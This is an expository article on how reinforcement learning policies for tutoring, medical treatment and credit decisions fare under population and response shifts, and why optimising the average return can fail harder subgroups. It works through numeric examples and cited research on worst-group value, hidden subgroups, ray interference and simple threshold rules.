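# How reinforcement learning policies perform when the population they serve changes, and why they can fail harder subgroups

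## Policies, populations and harder subgroups

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that raise a numerical score. Its best-known successes came in games, where the program practises in the same environment in which it later plays. Researchers have since tried it on decisions about people, such as when to tutor a student, how much of a drug to give a patient, and how a chatbot should answer someone who asks for help. In these settings, the program may learn from one mix of people and then serve another, as when a tutoring system developed at a selective university moves to a college that admits almost anyone. Results may then get worse, and the loss may fall mostly on those who already needed the most help.

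### A tutor as an example

A program might decide each week of a ten-week course whether to give a student a tutoring session. The *state* is what the program has on record about the student at that moment, such as the latest quiz score, the number of sessions so far and the week. The *action* is to tutor the student or not. The *reward* is a number assigned each week to express what the designers want. For example, a week without a session could earn 1 point, because the student keeps the time for other things, and a pass at the end could earn 20. The *return* is the total reward over the course. It is 30 for a student who passes without any sessions, 24 for one who passes after six sessions, and 10 for one who fails without any sessions.

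A *policy* maps what is on record about a person to an action. People write a *rule-based policy* by hand as explicit conditions, such as "tutor until estimated mastery reaches 85%". Reinforcement learning produces a *learned policy* by trying actions, or using records of past ones, and moving towards those that brought a higher return. Mastery and need affect this process only through the reward. If the designers had valued a free week at 5 points, a student who failed without tutoring would bring 50 points and a student who passed after six sessions only 40, so the policy with the highest return would let the student fail.

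Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition law P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r, and a distribution μ over starting states. The value of a policy π is its average return.

### A population as a mixture

A single Markov decision process assumes that any two students with the same record have the same chances of each outcome if they are given the same sessions. But real students differ in ways that no record captures. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) models such differences by giving each person a *context*, a characteristic that determines how he or she responds and stays fixed throughout that person's course of decisions. The paper's main example is visitors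 to a website; another is diabetes patients, whose blood sugar behaves differently depending on age and gender. The program may or may not have the context on record, and Hallak and colleagues concentrate on the case where it does not.

Each context g has its own decision process, M(g) = (S, A, P(g), r(g), μ(g)). The states S and actions A are the same for everyone, but the transitions P(g), rewards r(g) and starting points μ(g) may differ. A population is a set of shares w(g) that add up to one. For example, suppose 90% of a class are quick learners, who pass on lectures alone, and 10% are slow learners, who pass only with six sessions. The class then consists of two decision processes with weights 0.9 and 0.1.

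How finely to divide a population is a choice. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggest treating each patient as a separate context, since patients react differently to the same treatment. A *subgroup* is coarser: a set of people who respond to the policy's actions in a similar way, whether or not the record identifies them. A group at high risk of a bad outcome need not respond differently to treatment, as Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues point out in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review of statistical methods for mixed populations. For example, a quick learner who missed two weeks with flu is behind, and a sensible policy will tutor that student for a while, but this is only a difference of state, which a single Markov decision process can represent. A slow learner with the same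 quiz score responds differently to tutoring, and so follows a different process. If the record does not distinguish the two students, a policy that uses only the current record has to treat them alike.

A policy that uses the whole history can do somewhat better, since a student's reaction to earlier sessions is evidence about their subgroup. The program can also gather evidence with a *probe*, an action such as a short quiz that is meant to provide information rather than help directly. Both approaches take time, and Hallak and colleagues measure the resulting loss by *regret*, the gap between the return obtained and the return of an agent that knows each person's context and uses the right policy from the start. The algorithm loses some return on each new person until it has worked out the context, so in their setting total regret grows in proportion to the number of people served. When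 the course is too short to work out the context, they suggest aiming for the best worst-case result.

### What "hard" means

A subgroup is *harder* if it needs more help than others to reach the same outcome. For example, slow learners need six sessions to reach an outcome that quick learners reach with none.

Lower attainable return is a different matter, although the two often go together. An ideal policy gets only 24 points from a slow learner, against 30 from a quick one, but this gap exists because the designers award a point for each week without a session. Without that point, the policy could get 20 from either student, though the slow learner would need just as much tutoring as before. A student who has given up will fail whatever the tutor does, so the best policy by return offers no sessions and gets 10 points. A policy that wrongly leaves a slow learner alone also gets 10 points,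 because that student fails too, but its regret is 14, compared with 0 for the student who had given up. A bad result in a subgroup is therefore compatible with the policy having done everything possible there, and the result alone doesn't show whether it did.

A subgroup may also be hard to learn about, because it was rare in training or because its members' records look like everyone else's. This difficulty, too, is distinct from how much help the subgroup needs. In *Simulated Human Learning in a Dynamic, Partially-Observed, Time-Series Environment*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2025) compare a simulated class that is half weak students with one that is three-quarters weak. They call the second class harder to tutor and expect a lower reward from it, but describe it as slightly easier to probe, presumably because guessing that a student is weak would be right three-quarters of the time instead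 of half.

### What can change between training and use

A *population shift* changes only the shares w(g). For example, half of next year's class might be slow learners instead of a tenth, with each slow learner responding to tutoring just as before. Research on prediction calls this subpopulation shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under real changes in data, and *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) both express it as different mixture weights in training and in use.

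A *response shift* changes how people react to the same action, as when sessions move online and help less than before. The term can also cover the arrival of people unlike anyone in training, though usage varies. Yang and colleagues count such arrivals as a type of subpopulation shift, which is formally correct because the group's share has risen from zero. In practice, having no training data on a group is quite different from having too little, because there is no evidence about how its members respond. Koh and colleagues distinguish groups that are absent from training from those that are underrepresented, while allowing for mixed cases in which a group was present but very rare. According to *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), the usual measure of a changed response is not well defined for cases with no counterpart in the training data.

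Policies also change the states people reach, even when the population stays the same. Suppose the training records come from human tutors who stepped in whenever a student fell behind. Those records contain hardly any students who struggled alone for five weeks. A learned policy that withholds sessions will produce such students, and will then have to act in states about which it has almost no data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed records, describes this mismatch between the states in the records and the states under the new policy as systematic. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show that if a program copying an expert errs with probability ε in the states the expert would have reached, it can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one mistake leads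 to unfamiliar states and so to more mistakes. With an error rate of 1% and one decision a week for ten weeks, that is up to one mistake per student, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes.

These categories do not exactly match the textbook ones, which come from prediction and describe inputs x and outcomes y. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a traffic-light controller when the volume of cars in each lane changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines concept shift as a change in the relation p(y | x) itself. Response shift seems to fit under concept shift, but population shift fits under covariate shift only when the subgroup is recorded.

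To see why, suppose quick and slow learners are equally likely to score 60 on the first quiz, and the score is all the program has. In the old class, 90% of students with a 60 pass unaided, because 90% of them are quick. In the new class the figure is 50%. No student responds differently from before, and yet the relation between record and outcome has changed, which is concept shift by definition. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, work this out in general. The prediction for a given record is an average over the subgroups that might lie behind it,

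q(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, g) q(g | x),

where p stands for the old population, q for the new one, and the sum runs over subgroups. The first factor stays fixed under a population shift. The second moves with the shares, and the standard corrections for covariate shift leave an error that no amount of old data removes. So when an analyst finds that people with the same record now fare worse, the finding alone does not reveal whether people have changed or only their proportions.

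The policy may even change the share of each subgroup in the population. *Influencing Bandits* (2024) models a recommender system with two types of user, where the proportion of each type drifts in response to past recommendations. In tutoring, this could most obviously happen through dropout. If slow learners leave the course because they get no help, the pass rate among those who remain goes up.

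### The average and what it hides

Write V(π, g) for the *group value* of policy π: the average return, or the success rate where that is the measure, that it achieves in subgroup g. The value for the whole population is then

V(π) = Σ w(g) V(π, g),

each subgroup's share times its group value, added up. This is how Kirk and colleagues define the expected return of a policy in a contextual Markov decision process, as an average over contexts.

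Suppose a tutoring policy trained by reinforcement learning gets 95% of quick learners and 50% of slow learners through a course. If a tenth of the class are slow learners, the overall completion rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. If half are, it is 72.5%, even though the policy treats each student as it did before. The 18-point drop is the increase in the share of slow learners, 0.4, times the 45-point gap between the groups, which already existed when the overall rate was 90.5%.

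The average can also rise while the students who most need the tutor do much worse. If the slow learners' share falls from a half to a tenth while their success rate falls from 50% to 20%, and other students stay at 95%, the average rises from 72.5% to 87.5%. The *worst-group value*, the lowest of the group values, does show this decline, from 50% to 20%. It is also a lower bound on the average for any new population in which only the shares change, because a weighted average cannot fall below its smallest term. Yang and colleagues use the same fact for prediction errors, where protecting against every possible mix of known groups amounts to protecting the worst-served group.

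All this assumes that the group values don't change with the shares. That is reasonable for software that can tutor any number of students at once. But in a health programme with ten nurses, more patients in need means less time for each, so the group values depend on the shares.

### Three comparisons

A claim that a policy failed after a change of population always rests on a comparison. The simplest is with the policy's own earlier average, here 90.5% before the change and 72.5% after. This is weak evidence because it doesn't separate the policy's faults from the difficulty of the new population. Koh and colleagues give the example of a program that finds wheat heads in photographs, trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. Denser wheat makes the task harder for any program, including one trained on local fields. Kirk and colleagues note that a bad policy can also go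 undetected, because one that acts at random may show no drop at all.

Comparing the policy with one trained on the new population avoids this problem, because both policies then face the same people. If the policy trained on the new population also gets 72.5% of the half-and-half class through, training on the old class did no harm. If it gets 94% through, training on the old class lowered the pass rate by more than 21 points. In the wheat example, a model trained on a mixture of European and North American images scored 63.3% on the North American ones, against 49.6% for the model trained without them, so the shift itself accounted for 13.7 points. This comparison can be hard to make because it requires training data from the new population. Koh and colleagues could not train purely on the new population for any of their ten datasets, so they used mixtures. A policy trained on the new population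 also only approximates the best attainable one. Its training may have gone badly, or it may serve the new population well on average but a small subgroup poorly, so the comparison is worth making group by group.

Comparing a subgroup with the overall average requires the same caution. A standard model for spotting toxic online comments in the WILDS collection classified 92.2% of comments correctly overall, but only 56.0% in its worst group. A training method aimed at the worst group reached 70.0%, which shows that at least 14 points of the shortfall were avoidable. The gap between the group and the average could not have shown this by itself.

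Comparing a learned policy with a simple rule requires no training data from the new population, and it can show a school or clinic whether something simpler would have served these people better. The rule's performance is a lower bound on what was attainable, so if the rule does well where the learned policy does badly, a better outcome was possible. If both do badly, the comparison doesn't settle whether a better outcome was possible. A rule such as "Tutor everyone every week" may beat most policies on pass rates by taking up more of everyone's time, so a fair comparison looks at the return, or at the amount of help given, alongside the pass rate.

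Jiang and colleagues simulated a class of half strong and half weak students. Under a learned tutor that had achieved a 96.4% pass rate in its original class, 71.4% of the mixed class passed. The pass rate was 99.5% under a tutor trained on the mixed class and 99.6% under a rule. The drop from 96.4% to 71.4% can't be explained by the class being weaker, because nearly all of these students could pass with either alternative.

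## Why training for the average can leave harder subgroups behind

A learned policy remains the best one when the mix of people changes, provided that each person's record shows everything relevant about them and training has found the best action for every possible record. The explanations for why policies fail harder subgroups all assume that one of these conditions isn't met.

### When the mix does not matter

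Write v*(s) for the highest average return that any policy can achieve from starting state s. One might expect a trade-off between starting states, so that a policy has to give up something for weak students to do well for strong ones. RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a lecture on the mathematics of reinforcement learning, proves that no such trade-off exists when the states and actions are finite in number and the policy can see the state. In each state, the policy should take the action a that maximises

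r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v*(s′),

which is the immediate reward plus the best return attainable afterwards. The discount factor γ, a number below one, gives later rewards less weight. Following this policy for one step and then collecting v* is at least as good as v* itself. The same holds for two steps, three steps and so on, and in the limit the policy's own value is at least v* from every state.

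The best policy then doesn't depend on the share of students in each state. If a fraction μ(s) of the class starts in state s, the average return of a policy is the sum of μ(s) times its value from s. No policy can exceed the sum of μ(s)v*(s), and the policy above reaches that maximum whatever the fractions are. If each student's record included the label "quick" or "slow", the best policy would tutor the slow learners who benefit and leave the quick ones alone, whether slow learners made up 5% of the class or 50%. The average return would still differ between the two classes, but retraining could not improve it in either.

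Mo, Qi and Liu (2020), in *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules*, point out that for a single decision, such as whether to give a drug, the best unrestricted rule treats exactly those patients whose expected benefit is positive. Each decision depends only on that patient's expected benefit, so the same rule remains best when the mix of patients changes. It also remains best when the size of the benefit changes, as long as the better treatment for each patient doesn't.

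This result depends on the objective being an average over people. *Median Optimal Treatment Regimes* (2021) gives a counterexample in which the aim is to raise the population's median outcome. Whether one patient's improvement moves the median depends on everyone else's outcomes, so the best treatment for that patient can change when the population does. Rationing has a similar effect. If a college can pay for only fifty tutoring sessions, whether a student should get one depends on who else is in the class.

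The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the policy that is best everywhere. If the training class contains no slow learners, a policy that treats them terribly can still have the highest training average. So when the objective is an average and nothing is rationed, a population shift does avoidable damage only if something relevant is hidden, the set of allowed policies is too restricted to contain the best one, or learning is incomplete.

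### When the groups look alike

Suppose a tutor decides once per student whether to help, and cannot tell from the record which students are slow learners. Each success earns 1 point, and each use of help subtracts 0.10 points. Help raises a slow learner's chance of success from 0.10 to 0.95 and does nothing for anyone else. If slow learners make up a share p of the class, helping everyone changes the average score by 0.85p − 0.10 points per student. That is an improvement only if p exceeds 0.10/0.85, or about 12%.

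In a class with 5% slow learners, helping everyone would add 0.0425 points per student and subtract 0.10. The policy with the highest average return therefore helps nobody, and nine out of ten slow learners fail. This isn't a training error, and more data of the same kind would lead to the same policy. In a class that is half slow learners, helping everyone would add a net 0.325 points per student, and a policy that still helps nobody would miss that gain.

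The simulated classroom of Jiang and colleagues has a similar threshold. In its simplest course, constant tutoring raised the pass rate of the weakest students from 3.3% to 94.7%, and their average reward from 0.483 to 0.954. It lowered the average reward of the strongest students from 1.117 to 1.025, because it took up their time. In a class of only these two types, tutoring everyone would give a higher average reward than tutoring nobody if the weakest students made up more than about 16% of the class. In the simulation's typical class, where most students are in between, the average reward was slightly higher for tutoring nobody (1.021) than for tutoring everyone (1.017). A designer who looked only at reward would therefore have had a slight reason to tutor nobody, even though the pass rate was 84.1% without tutoring and 99.8% with it.

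A restricted policy class can have the same effect as a hidden subgroup. If the data distinguish two groups but the policy can't act on the difference, it must compromise between them, and the best compromise depends on each group's share of the population. Restrictions are often deliberate, since doctors and officials may want a rule simple enough to understand. Mo and colleagues illustrate the problem with rules that divide patients by a straight line through two measured characteristics. When they moved the centre of the patient population, the best line for the old population was no longer the best for the new one. *Optimal Policy Adaptation Under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap between the best policy in the class and the best policy of all as a systematic error.

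The restriction does no harm if the class includes the best possible rule. *Efficient and robust transfer learning of optimal individualized treatment regimes* (2023) proves that standard methods then still converge to that rule, even without correcting for the shift in recorded characteristics. But their estimate of how well the rule will do in the new population is wrong, so a clinic could have the right policy and still get results it didn't expect.

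### Expectations learned in training

Most records give some evidence about a person's subgroup without settling it. How a policy should read such evidence depends on how common the subgroup is. Suppose 40% of slow learners get a low score on a short quiz, against 20% of other students. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a student with a low score is a slow learner is

0.4p / (0.4p + 0.2(1 − p)).

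This probability is 9.5% when p = 5% and 67% when p = 50%. The 12% threshold now applies to this probability, so a single low score is not enough to justify help in the first class but is more than enough in the second.

Suppose each student takes two such quizzes before the tutor decides, and that the results are independent within each group. In the class with 5% slow learners, two low scores raise the probability that a student is a slow learner to 17%, while one low and one good score raise it to 7%. The best policy therefore helps only students with two low scores. Since 16% of slow learners get two low scores, 23.6% of slow learners succeed.

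If this policy moves to the class where half the students are slow learners, the slow learners' success rate remains 23.6%. It could be 95% if the policy helped everyone, which is best in this class because even a student with two good scores has a 36% chance of being a slow learner. A neural network trained in the first class can make the same mistake without explicitly estimating p, because training favoured actions that suited a class in which slow learners were rare.

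Enough evidence about a person can correct a wrong starting expectation, but a short course may end first. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, give the example of a news website that can make only a few recommendations before a new visitor leaves. They study Thompson sampling, a method that repeatedly draws one possible description of the person from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. If each action's average reward lies between 0 and 1, starting from the wrong beliefs costs at most

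2H² × d

in total reward, where H is the number of decisions and d is the total variation distance between the wrong and the right starting beliefs. For two subgroups that respond differently, d is just the change in one group's share.

This bound is useful only for small shifts. With ten decisions, if the share of slow learners rises from 5% to 6%, the loss is at most 2 points out of a possible 10. If the share rises from 5% to 50%, the bound is 90 points, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 10. Simchowitz and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no bound of this form can be better by more than a constant factor.

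Training on one population also affects how a policy gathers evidence. In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) examine policies trained to adapt quickly to new tasks. In their main illustration, a simulated robot learns to search for a target where targets appeared during training. When targets appear slightly further out, the search fails, and the robot never gets the information it needs to adapt. They also analyse a simplified version mathematically, in which a small fraction β of the training targets lie outside the usual area. In this version, the extra regret from ignoring a possible shift grows in proportion to the size of the shift divided by √β, so making these targets four times rarer in training doubles the extra regret. Similarly, a tutor whose quizzes are designed to tell apart the common kinds of student could fail to get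 the information it needs to adapt to a rare kind.

### Few examples of the harder group

A subgroup that is rare in training is also harder to learn about, even if the record identifies its members perfectly. A group with share p supplies about Np of N training cases, and the error in an estimated average shrinks in proportion to 1/√(Np). If 5% of 1,000 students are slow learners, there are 50 slow learners and 950 others. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, estimates for the slow learners are more than four times as uncertain as estimates for the others.

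How much this matters depends on the size of the benefit. If half of the 50 slow learners received help, 25 students in each half are enough to detect a rise in success from 0.10 to 0.95. But suppose help raises success only from 0.40 to 0.55, which still justifies its cost of 0.10. The estimated benefit then has a standard error of 0.14, and in about 36% of training sets it would fall below 0.10, so the policy would wrongly withhold help. With 950 students and the same benefit, this would happen about 6% of the time. In a course with many decisions, there is even less data for each decision, because the 50 slow learners are spread over different weeks and histories.

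Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the prediction error for a group as

σ²/n_g^a + τ²/n^b + δ,

where n_g is the number of training cases from the group and n is the total number. The first term shrinks only with data from the group itself. The second shrinks with data from anyone, since people have much in common, and δ is an error that no amount of data removes. If these constants are the same for every group, the training set that gives the lowest average error contains more than the minority's share of minority cases. For instance, with a = 1, a group that makes up 5% of the population should supply about 19% of the data. Someone who cares only about the average would therefore still have reason to over-sample a rare group, because an additional case teaches more where there are few.

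But a small share of the data does not always mean worse performance. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, took models that already had general training and trained them further on sets of fixed size, varying a given subgroup's share from 0% to 100%. A model that reads chest X-rays was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the further training included any. But a model that detects skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training included none from that source. Neither a group's rarity in the earlier training nor the model's initial accuracy on it reliably predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share. The distance between the model's internal representations of the groups was a better predictor. These models are classifiers, which don't have to learn the effects of actions, so the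 results may not carry over to a tutor. They do suggest that a low count of cases from a subgroup is not enough to show that too little data caused a failure.

Too little training data can also make a fully observable problem partially observable. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map, or it can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time. The robot learns to read every map of the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it misreads the maps of new zoos more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows would be better. The new maps still show where the otters are, but a robot that has seen too few maps in training can't extract that information.

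Ghosh and colleagues found a related failure in an experiment where a program guessed what an image showed until it was right. On new images, the learned policy often repeated the same wrong guess, because in training its first guess had been right and it had never needed a second. Policies that tried a different guess after a mistake did better. In tutoring, the equivalent would be a policy that classes a student as quick in week one and keeps withholding sessions as the student's scores fall.

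### How early success can delay the rest

In most reinforcement learning, the program learns from the results of its own actions, so what it can already do affects what it learns next. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa, Modayil and Pascanu, 2019) studies a consequence of this when one network has to learn a task with several components, such as serving several kinds of student. Under certain conditions, the network learns the components one at a time, with long plateaus in between, even though learning them in parallel would be faster.

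A small calculation shows how training for the average can neglect a harder subgroup. Suppose that for one kind of student the policy takes the right action with probability q and earns 1 point when it does, and that q is a logistic (S-shaped) function of a single adjustable number θ. The average reward for those students then rises with θ at a rate of q(1 − q). This rate is 0.25 when q is 0.5, but only about 0.02 when q is 0.02, because the policy rarely tries the right action and so rarely receives the reward for it. If q is 0.5 for quick learners, who make up 95% of the class, and 0.02 for slow learners, who make up 5%, the training signal for quick learners is about 240 times as strong. With supervised training on the right answers, using the standard loss, the signal for slow learners would depend on 1 − q, which is close to its maximum when q is small.

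The plateaus require interference as well as unequal pulls, which alone would only make progress uneven. Interference means that the components share parameters and a change that improves one makes another worse. The component with the stronger pull then improves first, until the policy has nearly mastered it. At that point its q(1 − q) is small again and the next component can start to improve, though by then the next component's q may be lower than it was at the beginning.

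Ray interference only delays learning, but if training stops on the first plateau, when the average is already high, the policy never learns what was delayed. Schaul and colleagues worked out the exact course of learning only for simplified problems, so their results show that the effect can occur, but not how common it is in tutoring or medicine. Learning from records of other people's decisions weakens the interference because the policy no longer generates its own training data. Language models similarly lose the learning signal on prompts they almost never answer correctly.

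### Choosing the final version

Training produces many versions of a policy, and developers usually keep the one with the best score on a validation set, a group of cases set aside for this purpose. If the score is an average, this choice can discard gains for a small group. Suppose one version succeeds with 97% of quick learners and 30% of slow ones, and another with 95% and 60%. In a class with 5% slow learners, the first version has the higher average, 93.65% compared with 93.25%. In a class that is half slow learners, its average would be lower, 63.5% compared with 77.5%.

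This effect can be large in prediction. Yang and colleagues cite Izmailov and colleagues (2022), who found that choosing models by average validation accuracy, without group labels, lowered accuracy in the worst group by more than 20%. The choice matters most when successive versions of a model differ a lot. Jiang and colleagues saw such differences in their learned tutor, whose reward rose and fell long after its training loss had settled. They chose the final version by a weighted average of the mean reward, the median reward and the pass rate. If the weakest students are a small minority, the median doesn't reflect how badly they do. The pass rate counts every failure equally, but in a class with few weak students it can still be high when most of them fail.

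### Why the direction of the change matters

The one-decision example also shows why moving from an easier class to a harder one does more damage than the reverse. Suppose the record contains no evidence about a student's subgroup. The policy trained on the half-and-half class helps everyone. In the class with 5% slow learners, it scores 0.0575 points per student less than helping nobody would, but it causes no failures. The policy trained on the easier class helps nobody. In the half-and-half class, it scores 0.325 points per student less than helping everyone would, a loss nearly six times as large. The losses differ because an unnecessary session wastes only 0.10 points, while failing to help a slow learner forgoes 0.75.

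Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern. With the tutor trained on the typical class, the pass rate fell to 71.4% when half the students were weak and to 58.2% when three-quarters were. With the tutor trained on the half-weak class, 99.9% of the typical class passed, more than with the tutor trained on the typical class itself. But it left students less free time, and its average reward there was 1.028 instead of 1.064. The loss was more than three times as large in the opposite direction, where the tutor trained on the typical class had an average reward of 0.899 in the half-weak class instead of 1.020.

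Part of this asymmetry is built into the simulation, where tutoring takes time but does not confuse or discourage anyone. Constant tutoring raised the pass rate of the strongest students from 97.9% to 100%. In real teaching, detailed guidance that beginners need can get in the way of more advanced learners, who have to reconcile it with what they already know. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a meta-analysis of the effect by Tetzlaff and colleagues, which covered 60 studies and almost 6,000 participants.

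If unneeded help does enough harm, the asymmetry reverses. Suppose a drug has the same cost and benefit as the tutoring above, but also lowers the success rate of people who don't need it from 0.95 to 0.15. Treating someone unnecessarily now loses 0.90 points, more than the 0.75 lost by leaving someone who needs the drug untreated. A policy trained where three-quarters of patients need the drug will treat everyone if it can't tell them apart. In a population where 5% need the drug, that policy does worse than treating nobody by 0.82 points per patient. Treating nobody where three-quarters need the drug does worse than treating everyone by 0.34 points. For treatments with serious side effects, moving from a sicker population to a healthier one may therefore be more dangerous than the reverse.

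### Telling the causes apart

These arguments explain how a policy can fail a harder subgroup, but they don't identify the cause in a given system. If a sepsis policy under-treats the sickest patients, it may lack a measurement that would identify them, it may have been trained on too few of them, or its developers may have chosen the wrong one of several saved versions. The remedy depends on the cause. Collecting more records of the same kind will not help if those records don't distinguish the sickest patients from the rest. Nor will adding a new blood test solve the problem if the developers discarded a better version because its average performance was slightly lower.

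Experiments can separate some of the causes. Developers can add subgroup membership to the record and retrain, which tests whether missing information was responsible. They can collect more cases from the group while keeping its weight in the average the same, which tests whether the group had too little data. Without retraining, they can also score the saved versions of the policy separately for each group.

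Jiang and colleagues found that, with students' mastery and motivation both visible, a learned tutor passed 92.1% of the typical class, while a rule with similar options passed 99.7% and earned about the same reward (1.066 against 1.061). The tutor therefore didn't fail more students in exchange for a higher reward, and hidden mastery or motivation could not have caused the failures, so incomplete learning is the most likely explanation. But the researchers tested harder classes only with both mastery and motivation hidden. The tutor in that test had also trained on a class with few weak students and been selected by an average score, so the fall in its pass rate to 71.4% could have come from any of these causes or from several together.

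## Why a rule that responds to need can survive a change of population

The rule "tutor until estimated mastery reaches 85%" compares each student's estimated mastery with a fixed number, so students further below that number get more sessions. The rule does not depend on how many slow learners a class has. If the shares of the subgroups change, the total amount of tutoring changes, but each student gets the same treatment as before.

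Suppose mastery C runs from 0 to 1, and tutoring closes the remaining gap at a rate k per session, so that after n sessions

C(n) = 1 − (1 − C(0)) e^(−kn).

Reaching 0.85 then takes ln((1 − C(0)) / 0.15) / k sessions. With k = 0.5, a student who starts at 0.7 needs 1.4 sessions and one who starts at 0.3 needs 3.1. If the second student also learns half as fast, with k = 0.25, that student needs 6.2. The rule delivers these amounts without using k, because the tutor checks mastery along the way and stops when the student reaches 0.85. It therefore also works under some response shifts. If sessions move online and k halves for everyone, each student gets twice as many sessions and still reaches 0.85.

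A fixed schedule is also a hand-written rule, but it doesn't adjust to need. With two sessions each, the first student would reach 0.89 and the second only 0.74, or 0.58 if k = 0.25. The threshold rule instead varies the number of sessions to bring both students to the same level. In one trial with real students, beginners did worse with a fixed sequence of problems than with a learned policy.

A learned policy can also respond to need. If estimated mastery is recorded, reinforcement learning may well arrive at something close to the threshold rule. The two are most likely to differ in situations that were rare in training. In an easy class, hardly anyone is still at 0.3 after four sessions, so training does little to shape what the policy does with such a student. The threshold rule gives everyone below 0.85 another session, including kinds of student nobody has met yet. This extrapolation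 can be wrong. A student who never learned fractions might have k close to zero in algebra, and the rule would keep assigning algebra sessions indefinitely.

### What the argument assumes

The rule responds to measured need, so the measurement has to be equally accurate in every group. Suppose a quiz overstates mastery by 0.10 for students who have practised on similar questions, so their tutoring stops when their true mastery is 0.75. A student who starts at 0.3 with k = 0.25 then gets 4.1 sessions instead of 6.2, and the school won't notice, because the student's recorded mastery is 0.85, the same as everyone else's.

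The estimate can also depend on the old population. Tutoring software may combine a student's own answers with what is typical of other students. Jiang and colleagues, whose hand-written rule passed nearly all of a harder simulated class, include a model of the student population in their system. If the estimate is halfway between the student's own score and an average of 0.95 from earlier classes, tutoring again stops at 0.75.

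Measurements can change because an organisation has started to rely on them. *Comment* (Stine, 2006), part of a debate among statisticians about classification methods, describes a model for identifying promising job applicants. The company needed two years to learn which employees had succeeded, and by then a different economy had brought different applicants. The company had also rearranged its application form to emphasise the questions that mattered most in the model. Stine has little doubt that the revised questions measured something else. A hand-written threshold applied to the same answers would have had the same problem.

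The threshold also has to mean the same thing for everyone. A mastery of 0.85 is useful only as a sign that the student will pass the exam. If the exam comes four weeks after the last session, a student who forgets 1% a week arrives with 0.82, and one who forgets 5% a week arrives with 0.69. Most thresholds are also arbitrary. Lenders commonly define default as three months of missed payments, but Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, points out that four months might be more useful if economic conditions changed.

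The college must also be able to provide the extra help. A quick learner who starts at 0.7 needs two whole sessions, and a slow learner who starts at 0.3 needs seven. A class of 100 with ten slow learners therefore needs 250 sessions. If the class has fifty slow learners, it needs 450. If the college can pay for only 250 and the quick learners take their two each, three sessions remain for each slow learner, who finishes at 0.67.

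One response to a shortage is to move the threshold. *Comment* (Gayler, 2006), a reply to Hand from the credit industry, says lenders do something similar. They want to control how many applications they decline, partly to manage their workload, so they prefer a predicted risk with an adjustable cut-off to a simple yes or no. A tutoring service that lowered its threshold whenever demand rose would keep its workload steady, but the help each student got would again depend on who else was in the class.

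### The case for simple methods

Hand's article makes a different argument, about simplicity. It concerns classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as borrowers who will repay and borrowers who won't. Hand compared linear discriminant analysis, an old method that adds up weighted measurements and applies a cut-off, with the best published result on each of ten datasets. On every dataset, the old method achieved at least 85% of the best method's improvement over simply assigning every case to the most common category. More complex methods get their additional improvement from finer details of the data, which Hand thinks are less likely to persist when the population changes.

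Hand tested this on personal loans from a large British bank, fitting a linear rule and a more complex decision tree to 2,500 of the first 5,000 borrowers, then applying both to other borrowers up to the 60,000th. At first the tree's errors were less costly, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th borrower. The loans ran for two years, so the bank would not have known which of the original borrowers had repaid, and could not have used the tree, until about the time its lead began to fade.

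This is evidence about simplicity, since both classifiers were learned from the same data and neither was written by hand. But the complex method only lost its lead, which is a weaker result than if it had done worse than the simple one. Stine wanted more real examples of complex models failing. In the *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand replied that critics could always answer an example by building a more elaborate model suited to that change. His point about hindsight is reasonable, but the general claim still rests on few real cases.

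Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, read the ten datasets differently. On more than half of them, the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method, and on one it made nearly six times as many. Friedman agreed that population drift is a reason not to fit a model too closely to its training data. But he said that most modern methods let the modeller control how closely they fit, through regularization, while older methods offer less control and may also fit too closely. The usual ways of choosing the amount of regularization test the model on more data from the old population, so they lead to too little regularization when drift is likely. Hand accepted this, but argued that a modeller who can't tell how much regularization is needed has no reason to expect the modern method to do better.

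Credit models commonly rely on data that are up to three years old when lenders first use them, and may then remain in use for three years or more. Gayler suggests combining a linear model with a tree. A lender could fit the linear model first and then fit the tree to the errors that remain. Most of the prediction would come from the linear model, which is more stable, and this would limit how far the combined model can deteriorate.

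This caution isn't needed when only the proportions of outcomes change. *Elaboration on Two Points Raised* (Holte, 2006) describes a way to calculate how a classifier will perform under every combination of outcome proportions and error costs. On Japanese credit data, a full decision tree was better for some combinations and a rule using a single piece of information was better for others. A lender can therefore work out in advance when to switch between them as the proportions of good and bad borrowers change. Holte adds that no comparable method existed for changes within a category, such as a change in the kind of borrower who defaults.

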